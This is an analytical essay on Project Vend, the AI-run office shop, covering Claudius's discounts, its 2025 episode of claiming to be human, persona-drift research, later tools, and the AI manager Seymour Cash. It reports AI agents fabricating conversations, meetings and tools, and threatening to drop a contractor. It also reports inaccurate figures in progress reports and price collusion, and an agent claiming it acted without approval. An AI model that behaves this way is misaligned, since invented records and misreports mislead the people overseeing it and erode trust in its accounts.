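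The evidence for blaming weak tools is mixed. Claudius would have been less likely to sell cubes below cost if it had been shown the cost. But it already had a search tool good enough to find Chocomel and didn't use it before quoting prices for the cubes. It lacked a procedure requiring it to look up the cost first. Anthropic counts prompts as scaffolding, so it can call this a scaffolding problem too. That definition is so broad that it covers almost any mistake an instruction or tool would have prevented. It helps in deciding what to fix but does little to explain why the model behaved as it did.

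Training to be helpful is the explanation that best fits the discounts and free items. Agents running Andon Labs' later machines gave discounts even when their instructions explicitly told them not to, so a missing instruction can't be the whole explanation in those cases. Andon Labs described all its agents as very sycophantic, meaning too eager to please, and its examples include OpenAI models as well as Claude. But it also found that reminding an agent of its profit goal could counterbalance the stream of customer requests. The tendency may therefore come from training and vary in strength with what the agent has recently read. None of these examples involves Sonnet 3.7, so they are only indirect evidence about the first phase.

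Helpfulness doesn't explain the Irn-Bru case well. The customer wanted the drink and was offering a large profit, so a shopkeeper trying either to please customers or to make money would have ordered it. Assistant training may encourage agreeable replies more than useful actions, but that explanation doesn't predict much, because it fits both granting too many requests and ignoring a good one.

Newer models are some further evidence that training plays a role. Petersson told Latent Space that models trained with more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, act less like assistants. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a simulation in which models competed for the highest balance. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, which is a very different fault from giving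 away tungsten. But the simulation had no office colleagues asking for discount codes, so the change in behaviour may owe as much to the setting as to the training.

The explanations are hardest to separate for the reversed discount plan. Claudius's announcement of the plan may have dropped out of its context window as newer messages filled it, or Claudius may have still had the announcement in context and given in because a customer asked nicely. Anthropic could have tested this by running the same model with the same tools and adding one line to every call, stating that the shop no longer offered discount codes. If Claudius had then stopped issuing them, forgetting would be the likelier cause, although the repeated reminder might also have made it more willing to refuse customers. If it had kept issuing them, forgetting could not be the reason. The second phase did not test this, because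 Anthropic changed the model, the instructions and the tools, and its employees were also growing tired of asking for deals. Even without an experiment, the log of the first discount code Claudius issued after the announcement would at least show whether the announcement was still in its context window.

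## The identity confusion of 31 March and 1 April 2025

On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with someone named Sarah at Andon Labs. The conversation never happened, and Andon Labs had no such employee. Overnight, Claudius began claiming to be human. It went back to normal on 1 April, after writing a note about a meeting that had not happened either. Anthropic says it does not understand what triggered the episode.

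### From Sarah to the blue blazer

When a real Andon Labs employee pointed out that Sarah did not exist, Claudius became "quite irked," in Anthropic's words, and threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services."

The founders don't mention Sarah when they describe this quarrel. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that he had been sending Claudius very short messages, as people do on Slack, while Claudius wrote to him in formal business prose. Claudius objected to his unprofessional tone, declared their agreement over and said it would find another company for the physical work. Anthropic and Backlund are probably describing the same exchange, since both mention the threat to replace Andon Labs and connect it to Claudius's claim to be human.

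During the night, Claudius claimed that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address in the television cartoon, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. From then on, it wrote as though it had a body. Petersson remembers Claudius giving the address as Andon Labs' headquarters and accusing Backlund of violating the agreement signed there. Petersson guessed that the address came up because it appears so often on the internet. The invented Venmo account may have had a similar origin.

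Customers were writing to Claudius at the same time, and Petersson said the idea of being human "trickled into" those conversations. One agent handled all the threads in the first phase, so the dispute with Backlund was probably still in the context window when an employee asked about a tungsten cube. Anthropic reported that on the morning of 1 April, Claudius told customers it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Petersson recalled a blue shirt and an appointment at the machine at 11:30 a.m. Anthropic's version of the clothes is right. The Decoder reproduces a screenshot of the Slack message to an employee named Connor in which Claudius mentions a navy blue blazer and claims to be at the machine.

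Employees replied that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. According to Petersson, Claudius got defensive and insisted it was a real person. Anthropic says the confusion alarmed Claudius, which tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. Its email tool could not send messages to the outside world, so they probably never received the emails directly. Anthropic has not published any of these emails.

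Then an employee, by now very uncomfortable, asked whether this was an April Fool's joke. Petersson said that Claudius took up the idea and reasoned that someone might have compromised it for the occasion. Anthropic writes that Claudius "eventually realized" what day it was, which makes it sound more as if Claudius worked this out on its own. If Petersson is right, Claudius accepted a customer's explanation, much as it had accepted customers' arguments for discounts.

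The usual figure for the length of the episode is 36 hours. It comes from the August 2025 interview, in which Petersson said "more than, like, 36 hours or something". The interview's introduction repeats the figure, along with Petersson's mention of a blue shirt, but it isn't independent evidence, because the host, Nathan Labenz, explained that Claude Opus 4 had written it from the transcript. By Anthropic's dates, the episode began in the afternoon of 31 March and ended on 1 April, so it must have lasted less than 36 hours, which is the time from noon on 31 March to midnight at the end of 1 April. The claims to be human began only overnight, so by the same dates they lasted less than a day.

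### The meeting in the notes

After the question about April Fool's Day, Claudius's notes contained an account of a meeting with Anthropic's security staff. In this account, the staff told Claudius that someone had modified it, as an April Fool's joke, to believe it was a real person. Petersson said the account read like a transcript of a long meeting in which senior security people concluded that Claudius had been compromised for 1 April and should apologise to everyone it had offended.

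Claudius then told employees the story of the prank, posted apologies to customers and stopped claiming to be a person. Neither company had staged a prank, so the explanation was false, and it also put the blame on Anthropic.

No public account mentions any notes recording that Claudius invented a colleague, rejected the correction and then invented a contract signing. The shop's chart runs to 17 April, and if Claudius looked up the episode during those last two weeks, it may have found only the prank explanation. That would be a poor guide, because it gives Claudius a reason to watch for tampering by staff but no reason to check its own claims about past conversations.

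### How a false note could have ended the confusion

Petersson, who said he was not an expert on the question, suggested that Claudius may have recovered because the notes of the meeting were "the perfect tokens" to cancel the effect of the earlier text in the context window. His main reason was that Claudius had been getting worse and then suddenly recovered.

This is a hypothesis that nobody has tested on Claudius. A language model produces text that fits the text it has already received. Before the note, Claudius's context window was contradictory, because the system prompt and the employees identified it as software while its own messages described a visit, a signature and a blazer. Admitting to being an AI would have left those messages unexplained, while defending them added more text that read as if a human shopkeeper had written it.

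The prank story resolved the conflict by making Claudius an AI that had claimed to be human because someone had tampered with it. An apology from an AI shopkeeper follows naturally from that story, and each apology added more text in which Claudius was an AI. Meanwhile, if the shop used a sliding window, the messages about the blazer moved closer to dropping out of it.

On this account, the note could work without Claudius retrieving it, because its text was still in the recent history during the first hours. The same was true of Sonnet's unread summaries in the simulation. The stored copy would matter only later, and neither company has reported whether Claudius ever opened it.

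There is some evidence that a short passage can outweigh a long history. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted one exchange of about 78 tokens into records of long coding sessions in which models had moved away from their usual assistant-like manner. The exchange reminded the model that it was an AI assistant without personal preferences and showed it the required output format. This restored the usual manner in nearly all the models they measured. But when they tested other output formats, an exchange with the same structure and no reminder about identity worked equally well. The interruption may therefore have mattered more than the content, and perhaps any clear break would have had the same effect on Claudius. The comparison is loose, since Ding and colleagues studied style and expressed preferences, not claims like Claudius's that it owned a blazer.

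The order of events is a problem for the hypothesis. If Petersson remembers correctly, Claudius had already considered that someone might have compromised it before it wrote up the meeting. The employee's question could have caused the recovery, and the note may only have recorded it. Andon Labs could have tested this by restoring the agent's history to the moment before the note, running it forward many times with the notes tool switched off, and counting how often Claudius still recovered. But Backlund told Latent Space that the code they had taken over from the simulation made the agent hard to restart.

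### How the same kind of note could fix an error in place

The story of the prank was false, but it led Claudius back to the true belief that it was an AI. A different false story could have reinforced its mistake. Suppose Claudius had written up a meeting in which security inspected its badge and confirmed that it was a human employee. That note would have fitted its earlier messages equally well, explained the employees' objections as a misunderstanding, and let Claudius cite security the next time someone challenged it.

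Researchers have seen agents get stuck in this way on simpler tasks. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined agents that write a reflection after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. The agent wrote reflections on 50 household tasks in a text-based simulation. On 16 of them, at least half of the later reflections were near copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections on those 16 tasks mentioned the object the task was about. In one task, the agent had to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. It wrote 14 reflections about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulation restated the correct task at the start of every attempt. Claudius also had the correct information available throughout, because its system prompt described it as a digital agent.

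Dixit and colleagues then erased the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of the 16 tasks on the first try. With its reflections, those two had taken seven and eight attempts. It still failed the other 14 within ten attempts, so false reflections were at most part of the problem there. The agent ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old and weak model. GPT-4o mini named the right object every time, which suggests that a better model is less likely to write this kind of false note, but it also solved only two of the tasks.

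*MemDoctor* (2026) reports experiments that deliberately distorted facts in agents' memory. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distortions were still there, and the agents cited the distorted record in 97% of their wrong answers. Their failure rate was 43 percentage points higher than without the distortions. The agents usually had no reason to doubt the record. The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) classes an agent's unchecked assumption that its memory is accurate as a type of hallucination.

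An error can also spread into new records. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes an error that affects later behaviour from one that the agent writes into memory again as a result. Claudius's apologies were close to the second kind, because they put the story of the imaginary prank into Slack, where customers could later quote it. Deleting the original note would not have removed the story from the shop's records.

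### What might have started it

Anthropic describes Claudius as snapping into "a mode of roleplaying as a real human". *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a post on Anthropic's alignment research blog, uses the blazer message as an example of a broader theory. Under this theory, a language model first learns to simulate the many characters in its training text, most of them human. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant. Because the model builds the Assistant partly from human characters, it sometimes simulates an Assistant who is literally human. The post's other example is o3, an OpenAI model that sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro.

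Claudius had a good deal of material for a human character. The system prompt made it a business owner with a home office, and the founders had given it a surname, Sonnet. In ordinary text, someone who quarrels with a contractor over a signed agreement is nearly always a person, and a person would have gone somewhere to sign it and worn clothes. Role-play therefore explains the content of the episode well, but not its date, since Claudius was a shop owner for the whole month and no account has it claiming a body before 31 March. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. The theory also fits almost any human-like behaviour, so one more example adds little support.

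Another possibility is that Claudius was reacting to real inconsistencies in the set-up. Anthropic says Claudius discovered some of them, including that its supposed email was really Slack. That mismatch could have contributed directly to the quarrel, because Backlund's brief replies were normal for Slack but would seem curt in business email, the standard Claudius was applying. Andon Labs was also secretly acting as the wholesaler, so the same few people were writing to Claudius in two roles. "Sarah" could have come from confusion about who had said what, though there is no direct evidence for this. The inconsistencies explain Claudius's suspicion of Andon Labs better than they explain its claim to have a body, and they too were present all month.

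The length of the history may also have mattered. Backlund told Latent Space that very full context windows tended to derail the early models, which their developers had not trained for such long inputs. After 18 days, the first messages between Claudius and Andon Labs had probably left the window, so nothing in its visible history would have contradicted the signing ceremony. Its own recent mistakes were still visible. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models make more errors when their earlier errors remain in the context, and do better on a suitable task when they see only the last few turns. This could explain how Claudius went from inventing a colleague to inventing a signing in one night. But its window was presumably full for much of the month, and in the simulation some agents failed long before theirs had filled.

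Chance probably decided the timing. A model's output is partly random, and in Vending-Bench the same Claude model produced both the best run and the emails to the FBI under identical conditions. An invented conversation is a common kind of hallucination, and a different reply from Claudius to the correction about Sarah might have ended the matter that afternoon. The most plausible account is that the human role supplied the material for the story, the mismatch between Slack and email made a quarrel more likely, and Claudius's own messages kept the story going. Since there was only one episode, nobody can estimate how much each cause contributed.

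### Research on persona drift

Persona drift is a model's gradual movement away from the character that its developers or instructions assigned to it. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) and *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) both cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues, which found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation. Li and colleagues suggested that the system prompt loses influence as a conversation grows because it makes up less and less of the text. If this happened to Claudius, a line identifying it as a digital agent would have gradually lost influence as weeks of business correspondence accumulated.

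More recent studies make this explanation less convincing. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three models as they played 275 different roles, and compared it with the same models' activity when behaving normally. This gave them a scale of how close a response is to the default Assistant. In conversations of up to 15 turns, models stayed near the Assistant end when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in philosophical discussions about AI and in conversations with emotionally vulnerable users.

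A chat about restocking is much more like the coding and writing tasks, so these results would not have predicted trouble on 31 March. They fit the next morning better, because messages that press a model to reflect on its own nature were among those that caused drift, and employees were by then telling Claudius that it had no body. Petersson also said that it kept getting worse. However, Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the scale depended mostly on the latest user message and much less on its previous position. If Claudius worked the same way, a plain request for a tungsten cube should have brought it back towards the Assistant, yet it answered such requests as if it were human.

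Lu and colleagues produced the most striking resemblance artificially, by pushing the internal activity of Qwen 3 32B away from the Assistant. When told that it was an economist, the model claimed to have been born in São Paulo. As a debugger, it claimed to be Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience. These inventions are of the same sort as the contract signing. The study shows that a model can produce a human biography once it has left its default character. It does not explain why Claudius did so, and none of the three models studied was a Claude.

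The coding sessions that Ding and colleagues studied are closer to the shop in length, with up to 9,643 agent steps. After reading one such session, 17 of 23 models shifted noticeably in manner. The shift was usually present at the first measurement and did not grow afterwards, which counts against a gradual loss of character. The models still answered direct questions about identity nearly normally. The size of the effect is uncertain, because in the larger set of 57 sessions different AI judges disagreed even about its direction.

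The failure of "Paul", a personal assistant running on Claude Opus 4.5, is more instructive. In February 2026, after a series of automatic status checks, the agent began referring to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message its user on Discord, the chat service they were using. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, first suspected that the repetitive checks had gradually displaced the character. He replayed the incident and variations on it 46 times with Paul's description in the system prompt, and the agent never failed. He then found the cause in the scaffold, which supplied the description when a session started but left it out of every later turn. When he reproduced that fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed, and a single status check was enough to trigger the failure.

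Nobody has reported a similar fault in the shop, and it would not explain Claudius's behaviour very well. Without its description, Paul's agent called itself Claude, an AI assistant, whereas Claudius claimed to be a man wearing a tie. Paul's case still shows the need for caution in diagnosing such failures. Fraile Navarro could rule out the natural explanation, a long, repetitive history, only because he had the complete session and the source code, neither of which is public for Claudius. Research on persona drift describes similar behaviour and may account for parts of the episode, but on present evidence it does not explain why the episode began.

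### Whether Claudius fully recovered

Anthropic reports that Claudius returned to normal operation and no longer claimed to be a person, and Petersson agrees that it behaved normally afterwards. Both are judging by its messages. Paul's agent is a reason for caution, because it shows that a model can sound like its old self and still describe itself quite differently when asked. When the user contradicted it, ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of the 37 failed sessions. In a follow-up, Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had apparently recovered whom he was talking to. Only one still answered as Paul, compared with all 17 agents that had an intact system prompt.

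Backlund also told The Cognitive Revolution that on a few other occasions the agent had invented stories and then looked for a way out of them. Once it mentioned a friend it had met a year earlier at a conference on international snacks. When customers asked it to invite this friend to speak at the office, it replied that they had only chatted briefly and that it wouldn't feel comfortable asking. Backlund did not date the incident. If it happened after 1 April, Claudius was still inventing a human past after the story of the prank had led it to stop claiming outright to be human.

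## Business software and required procedures in the second phase

When Anthropic reported on the first phase in June 2025, Andon Labs had already begun to improve the scaffold. Over the following months, the two companies gave Claudius newer models, business software and a procedure to follow before it quoted a price. The shop began to make money. But so much changed at once that the published results can't show how much each change helped.

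### The new tools and their records

Claude Sonnet 4 replaced Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 4.5 later replaced Sonnet 4. Anthropic did not train either new model to run a shop. Because a model retains nothing between calls, changing models did not by itself erase anything Claudius knew about the business. Each new model could read whatever notes and history Andon Labs carried over, but neither company says how much it kept.

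Claudius also received a CRM, which tracks customers, suppliers, orders and deliveries. In the first phase, order details were in Slack threads and any notes Claudius had made, so it had to remember a customer before it could check whether they were still waiting. A CRM can usually list every open order. It also makes some gaps visible, such as an empty field where a delivery date should be, while nothing in a notepad would show that Claudius had never written a note.

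Anthropic doesn't describe the fields in this CRM or say whether Claudius or the software filled them in. In the August 2025 safety report from Andon Labs, one agent mentions "Order #46" and another "Task #442". If the agents didn't make up these numbers, the software probably stored orders and tasks as separate numbered entries.

The inventory system now also showed purchase costs. According to *Нейросеть за прилавком* (2026), an article in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, the first-phase losses were less Claudius's fault than that of the people who had built the system without this display. That defence is fair for goods already in stock, because their purchase price could drop out of the context window while they were still for sale. It is weaker for the tungsten cubes, because the system can't show a purchase price for something the shop has never bought.

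Claudius needed a supplier's current price for new items. It could search the web in the first phase, but now it also had a browser, so it could open retailers' pages, check prices and delivery times, and compare suppliers. Because retailers can change their pages at any time, Claudius still had to save a price to know later what the supplier had charged.

Another tool created payment links, which let Claudius collect the money before it ordered the goods. Each completed payment records how much the customer paid, even if Claudius makes no note of it. A working link also sends the money to the right place without Claudius having to recall an account name, which would have prevented the earlier mistake with Venmo.

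Claudius could also create Google Forms for feedback and read the answers. A form could have kept the tally of product requests that Petersson originally wanted, because it adds up answers automatically. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claudius used one this way.

The reminder tool addressed the problem of notes that agents never reread. A reminder appears in the context window at a set time, so Claudius only has to make a good decision when it sets the reminder and doesn't have to remember to look for it later. With this tool, it could have reminded itself to reconsider the Irn-Bru offer before the next supply order. Anthropic gives no figures for how many reminders Claudius set or what it did when they arrived.

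### A person still approved purchases

Claudius could collect money through a link, but Anthropic gave it no payment interface so that it would always check with a person before buying. As in the first phase, Claudius requested each purchase and someone else decided whether to make it.

People also checked some of the agents' other work. In one example from Andon Labs, an agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing its language-processing algorithms, but the email failed human review and was never sent. Andon Labs' staff also processed refunds by hand.

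The Wall Street Journal's newsroom, which tested Claudius for three weeks from mid-November 2025, had looser rules. According to Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the Journal reporter's account, a person had to approve orders at first, but Claudius could later make single purchases of up to $80 on its own, from a starting budget of $1,000. Anthropic's statement that Claudius always checked with a person can't have applied to the newsroom after that change.

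The newsroom machine had no sensors or locks. The reporter received the goods, loaded them and logged what was inside, and sales at the touchscreen updated the stock figures in real time. If someone took a can without paying, the inventory would still list it. Better software made the count easier for Claudius to consult, but its accuracy depended on the reporter logging the goods correctly and customers recording their purchases at the touchscreen.

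An agent's own description of its purchasing tools can be wrong too. A GPT-5 agent at one of Andon Labs' machines told Backlund that it had a script that filled an Amazon shopping cart and then left a person to place the order. When he questioned this, it gave him the script's name and a list of its inputs. The script did not exist, and the only true part of the agent's account was that a person had to make the final purchase.

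### One request in both phases

Suppose an employee asks for a case of imported soda. The supplier charges $24 including shipping and needs ten days to deliver. The example is invented, but it follows Anthropic's description of each phase.

| Step | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Quote | Claudius offers the case for $20 by Friday, without looking up the cost. | Claudius checks the supplier's page, as its prompt tells it to, and offers the case for $32 in two weeks. |
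| Payment | The customer can still change her mind after Claudius has ordered. | Claudius sends a payment link, and the customer pays $32. |
| Order | Claudius asks Andon Labs to order a case that will lose $4. | Claudius asks a person to buy a case that will earn $8. |
| Follow-up | The terms are in a Slack thread and perhaps in a note. | The CRM can hold the order, and a reminder can come up on the delivery date. |

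The result improves by $12 before any fee for physical work. The customer might refuse to pay $32, but then the shop breaks even instead of losing $4. Anthropic reports that checking first tended to make quotes higher and waits longer, but both became more realistic.

Most of the improvement comes from checking the price before making the offer. If Claudius had offered $20 and then found that the item cost more, it would have had to choose between selling at a loss and breaking a promise, and it had trouble disappointing customers. An instruction to look up the price first might have prevented many of the bad quotes even without new software. The payment link protects the shop against customers who order something unusual and never pay for it.

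### A rule in the prompt and a lesson learned

Anthropic counts these required checks among the most effective changes it made. It concludes that bureaucracy matters, because procedures and checklists provide "a kind of institutional memory" that helps employees avoid common mistakes. A new shop assistant who has never seen a special order lose money can still follow a rule to check the supplier's price before making an offer.

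Claudius was in the same position as the new assistant, even when the mistake behind a rule was its own. It had sold cubes below cost, but the people running the project drew the conclusion and made it an instruction. They probably put this instruction in the system prompt, in which case the scaffold supplied it with every call and Claudius could follow it without remembering the cubes or knowing that they were the reason for it.

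To learn the lesson on its own, Claudius would have had to notice the loss, work out the cause, record a conclusion and apply it to the next request. It had failed at the last step before, when it planned to end discount codes and then abandoned the plan.

The two companies could have deleted the instruction after a few months to see whether Claudius would keep checking prices because of its own notes. If it did, it would have learned, at least in the sense that its records had changed its conduct. A return to quick, low quotes would have meant that only the people running the project had learned. Neither company reports such a test, though Anthropic's own description suggests that only the people had learned.

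Anthropic also writes of "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it describes doing this by prompting. It doesn't mention any software that blocked a quote until Claudius had looked at a supplier's page. Other agents at Andon Labs' machines gave discounts after being explicitly told not to, so Claudius could presumably ignore a procedure too. A model like this may find it easier to follow a rule to check prices than a rule against discounts, because researching a product helps the customer, while refusing a discount disappoints them.

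Someone also has to see or foresee a mistake before they can write a procedure to prevent it. When customers found a new way to cost the shop money, a person had to notice and write another instruction. Many human organisations work this way, and it made the shop more reliable. But it also makes the better results in the second phase poor evidence that Claudius had become better at learning from experience.

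### The results

Anthropic's chart of profits over time for all locations combined shows that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared as the second phase went on. Claudius named the business "Vendings and Stuff". San Francisco got a second machine, and Anthropic opened shops in New York and London because employees outside San Francisco felt left out, so the expansion reflects the shop's popularity more than its profits.

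Anthropic also concedes that the business could not yet reliably profit from even its most popular items. This is compatible with the chart, because one product can lose money in a week when the others earn enough to cover it. The chart also combines the locations, so it could include a shop that was still losing money.

Some of the profit came from custom merchandise. Anthropic and Andon Labs added a second agent, Clothius, to design and order it, with tools for placing images on objects such as T-shirts and hats. Its most popular product was an Anthropic-branded stress ball. Many of its products made a decent profit, though hats with the "Vendings and Stuff" name sold very cheaply. Anthropic says it isn't entirely sure why, which suggests that the reason wasn't obvious even from the project's own records.

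Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could put logos on the cubes itself. Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop paid for any of the machine. If Andon Labs paid for all of it, the profit on the cubes excludes a substantial expense.

Anthropic thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its role was clearly separate, which left Claudius free to concentrate on food and drinks. The division probably also helped Claudius's memory, because Clothius took the design requests and so kept unrelated conversations out of Claudius's context window.

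### Andon Labs' less favourable figures

On 28 August 2025, Andon Labs wrote that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. Anthropic's December account seems to conflict with this because it described a different set of machines over a different period.

Andon Labs described seven machines at the offices of several AI and AI-adjacent companies, with six language models and more than 500 users, while Anthropic described only its own shops. Some of Anthropic's machines were probably among the seven, but Andon Labs doesn't identify them. The business name can't be used to identify them either, because an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, also told Petersson that it worked for "Vendings and Stuff".

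The dates explain only part of the difference. Anthropic's chart continues into the autumn, after Andon Labs published its figures, but some of the changes Anthropic groups under the second phase were already in place by August. At one location, an AI chief executive had been working with two other agents for months. Sonnet 4 was also in use. The new arrangements therefore did not make the machines profitable immediately.

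The companies also measured different things. Total sales at the seven machines had passed $14,000, or about $2,000 per machine. Even at a 10% margin, each machine would have earned only about $200 in all, which few people would call meaningful. A shop can also have several profitable weeks without recovering its earlier losses. The San Francisco shop lost roughly $200 in the first phase, so at a profit of $20 a week it would have needed ten weeks to recover that.

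The machines as a group had probably made little or no money by late August, and Anthropic's shops were probably making a profit in most weeks by December. Anthropic's written account gives no total profit, and neither company says whether the figures include the cost of running the models or all the unpaid human help.

### Why no single change explains the improvement

Between the phases, Anthropic and Andon Labs changed the model, the tools and the prompts, and the customers changed their behaviour. If each of these four factors has an old and a new version, there are 16 possible combinations. The first phase had all the old versions, and the end of the second had all the new ones. Comparing those two shows the combined effect of the four changes, but not how much each one contributed. The companies also added new agents and locations along the way, which makes the effects even harder to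 separate.

Anthropic marked on one of its charts when the CRM and the new machines arrived. An improvement just after the CRM arrived would be some evidence that it helped, but a new prompt or a quieter week on Slack could cause the same improvement.

A change in the range of products can also change the overall margin. Suppose snacks only break even and custom merchandise has a margin of 40%. If merchandise grows from nothing to half of all revenue, the overall margin rises from 0% to 20%, even though Claudius prices its snacks as before. Comparing the same products in both phases would remove this effect, but Anthropic published margins for the 15 best-selling products only for the project as a whole.

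The effect of customers' behavior is the hardest to separate from the effects of the other changes. Anthropic says that better prompts reduced unwise discounts, but also that its employees had begun to tire of asking for deals. If they asked half as often, Claudius would give half as many discounts even if it were just as easy to persuade as before. Checking whether it had become harder to persuade would require the share of requests it granted, and so a count of refusals as well as discounts. Claudius also had a manager by then, an agent called Seymour Cash, though Anthropic suspects that the shop may have made money in spite of it.

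The newsroom test shows how much the customers could matter. Claudius first ran there on Sonnet 3.7, the model from the first phase, and kept firmly to its rules while only a handful of employees could write to it. After the newsroom opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists, its resistance weakened as they haggled with it. The account mentions no change of model at that point. The growing message history may have contributed, so this isn't a clean comparison either, but the result makes it hard to credit good conduct to the software alone.

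Anthropic could have learned more by introducing changes at different times in different cities. For example, it could have given New York the CRM a month before London and compared how many orders each shop lost. However, Anthropic calls Project Vend a free-form experiment. Its aim was to find out what might go wrong, and constant changes are less of a problem for that purpose.

The price check still probably deserves some of the credit, because it directly addressed a specific fault of the first phase, when Claude made offers without looking up the cost. There is less reason to credit the procedure or the tools with the fall in discounts, since customers had begun asking for discounts less often and Anthropic had also changed the prompts and added a manager.

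### The shop in 2026

Little is public about the shop after December 2025. The news site Observer reported in May 2026 that the business had eventually become profitable, but it gave no figures and relied on Anthropic's account. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Petersson as saying in June that within six months the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". He added that he didn't think humans could do much better. Counting from spring 2025, six months leads to autumn, which fits Anthropic's chart. But Petersson's company built the software, and neither it nor Anthropic has published accounts for 2026 or results from a person running the same shop.

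Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, had trouble with its records around the same time. It took orders from about 25 Fortune journalists for a conference. According to Lichtenberg, it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the event. The goods arrived just in time. Petersson said that such an agent is very good at a single task but gets overwhelmed by a hundred at once. A CRM would not necessarily have prevented this, because an agent can wrongly mark an order as complete. Software that marked an order as bought only after the seller confirmed it would have prevented the false entries.

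In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco store run by Luna, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In *On Running a Real Business*, a post written 13 days after the opening, Luna says it has tools for the store's bank account, purchasing, inventory, sales data and staff schedules, and claims to have changed employees' schedules without prior human approval. Luna was replying to sceptics on the forum Hacker News, one of whom had asked for logs that separated human decisions from the AI's. It gave examples from its week but published no logs, so its own statement is the only evidence for the schedule changes. By May, Luna had also estimated that the store cost about $14,300 a month to run and brought in $6,000 to $8,000, Observer reported, which implies a monthly loss of about $6,300 to $8,300.

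## Targets, notes and messages between the AI manager and the shopkeeper

In the second phase, Anthropic and Andon Labs gave Claudius an AI manager called Seymour Cash. Petersson told Latent Space that Claudius hadn't been putting the shop's finances first. So Andon Labs prompted the new agent as hard as it could to be a capitalist and put profit above everything else. Cash took the job after a disputed staff vote.

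Cash had a tool for setting "objectives and key results", a management method that attaches a number to each goal. Anthropic's examples are selling 100 items in a week and making no sales at a loss. Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for the agents, where it and Cash also discussed strategy. In CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*, Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's frontier red team, said the two negotiated until they agreed on a price to charge an employee.

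Backlund said Claudius now ran as several parallel branches, each handling its own Slack threads, with some shared memory. Neither company says how much memory the branches shared or which branch reported to Cash. A promise made in one thread might never have reached Cash if the reporting branch hadn't seen it.

### Required reports and what the agents added

Claudius was required to report on its work. Cash's targets were voluntary if Cash decided when to set them, but its unpublished prompt may have required them. Either way, the agents wrote more than they had to. No known instruction required the congratulations and capital letters that came to fill the channel.

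In one published message, Cash praises Claudius for the day's revenue, sets out progress towards a quarterly target and asks it to monitor quotes for tungsten. The message ends with "Execute with discipline. Build the empire." The channel was meant for discussing revenue and targets. Cash added the talk of empire itself, though a prompt to be fiercely capitalist may have encouraged it.

The same message sets two rules. Cash must approve all financial decisions, and every item must sell at a margin of at least 50%, so one that costs the shop $24 has to sell for at least $48. Anthropic doesn't say whether its staff wrote these rules or Cash made them up.

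The shop evidently did not always follow the margin rule. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's chart of the best-selling products, which shows branded hats selling at a loss of about 50%. The chart covers the whole project, so some of those hats may have sold when the rule wasn't in force. But no software is known to have enforced either the rule or the instruction to check prices.

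### A progress report with a wrong figure

Cash's message gives a revenue target of $15,000 for the third quarter, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The gap is wrong:

$15,000.00 − $2,649.20 = $12,350.80

Cash's figure is $63.55 too low. The percentage beside the current revenue, 17.7%, is correct.

Cash probably wrote down a plausible number without doing the subtraction. The figure is unlikely to be out of date, because the gap shrinks as revenue grows, so a figure from an earlier message would have been too high unless refunds had since reduced the total. Anthropic prints the message without comment.

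The error is about half a percent and probably had no effect on what Claudius did next, but it is still a useful warning about the shop's records, because the message looks like careful bookkeeping, with labelled lines and amounts to the cent. Claudius had both numbers it needed to check the result. If it had copied the gap into its next report without checking it, two records would have agreed and both would have been wrong. Software that calculated the gap from the sales data would have prevented the error.

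The target was also ambitious. If the message refers to July to September 2025, Cash wanted about as much revenue in one quarter as all seven of Andon Labs' machines had made in total by 28 August. The day's revenue was $408.75, and the shop needed about 30 more days like it to reach the target. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

### Eight approvals for every refusal

After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than 100 requests from Claudius to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many, so it refused about one in nine.

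Anthropic points out that refunds and store credits give up the whole of the revenue, while a discount gives up only part. The fall in discounts therefore doesn't establish that the shop gave away less money. Suppose that D, F, R and C are the monthly values of discounts, free items, refunds and credits before Cash arrived, and that the average value of each kind stayed the same. Then:

- Cash saved the shop 0.8D + 0.5F.
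- Cash cost the shop an extra 2R + C.

With invented values of $200 for discounts, $100 for free items, $150 for refunds and $100 for credits, Cash would save the shop $210 and cost it $400. If discounts had been worth $600, Cash would save it $530 and still cost it $400. Anthropic hasn't published the real amounts, so outsiders can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

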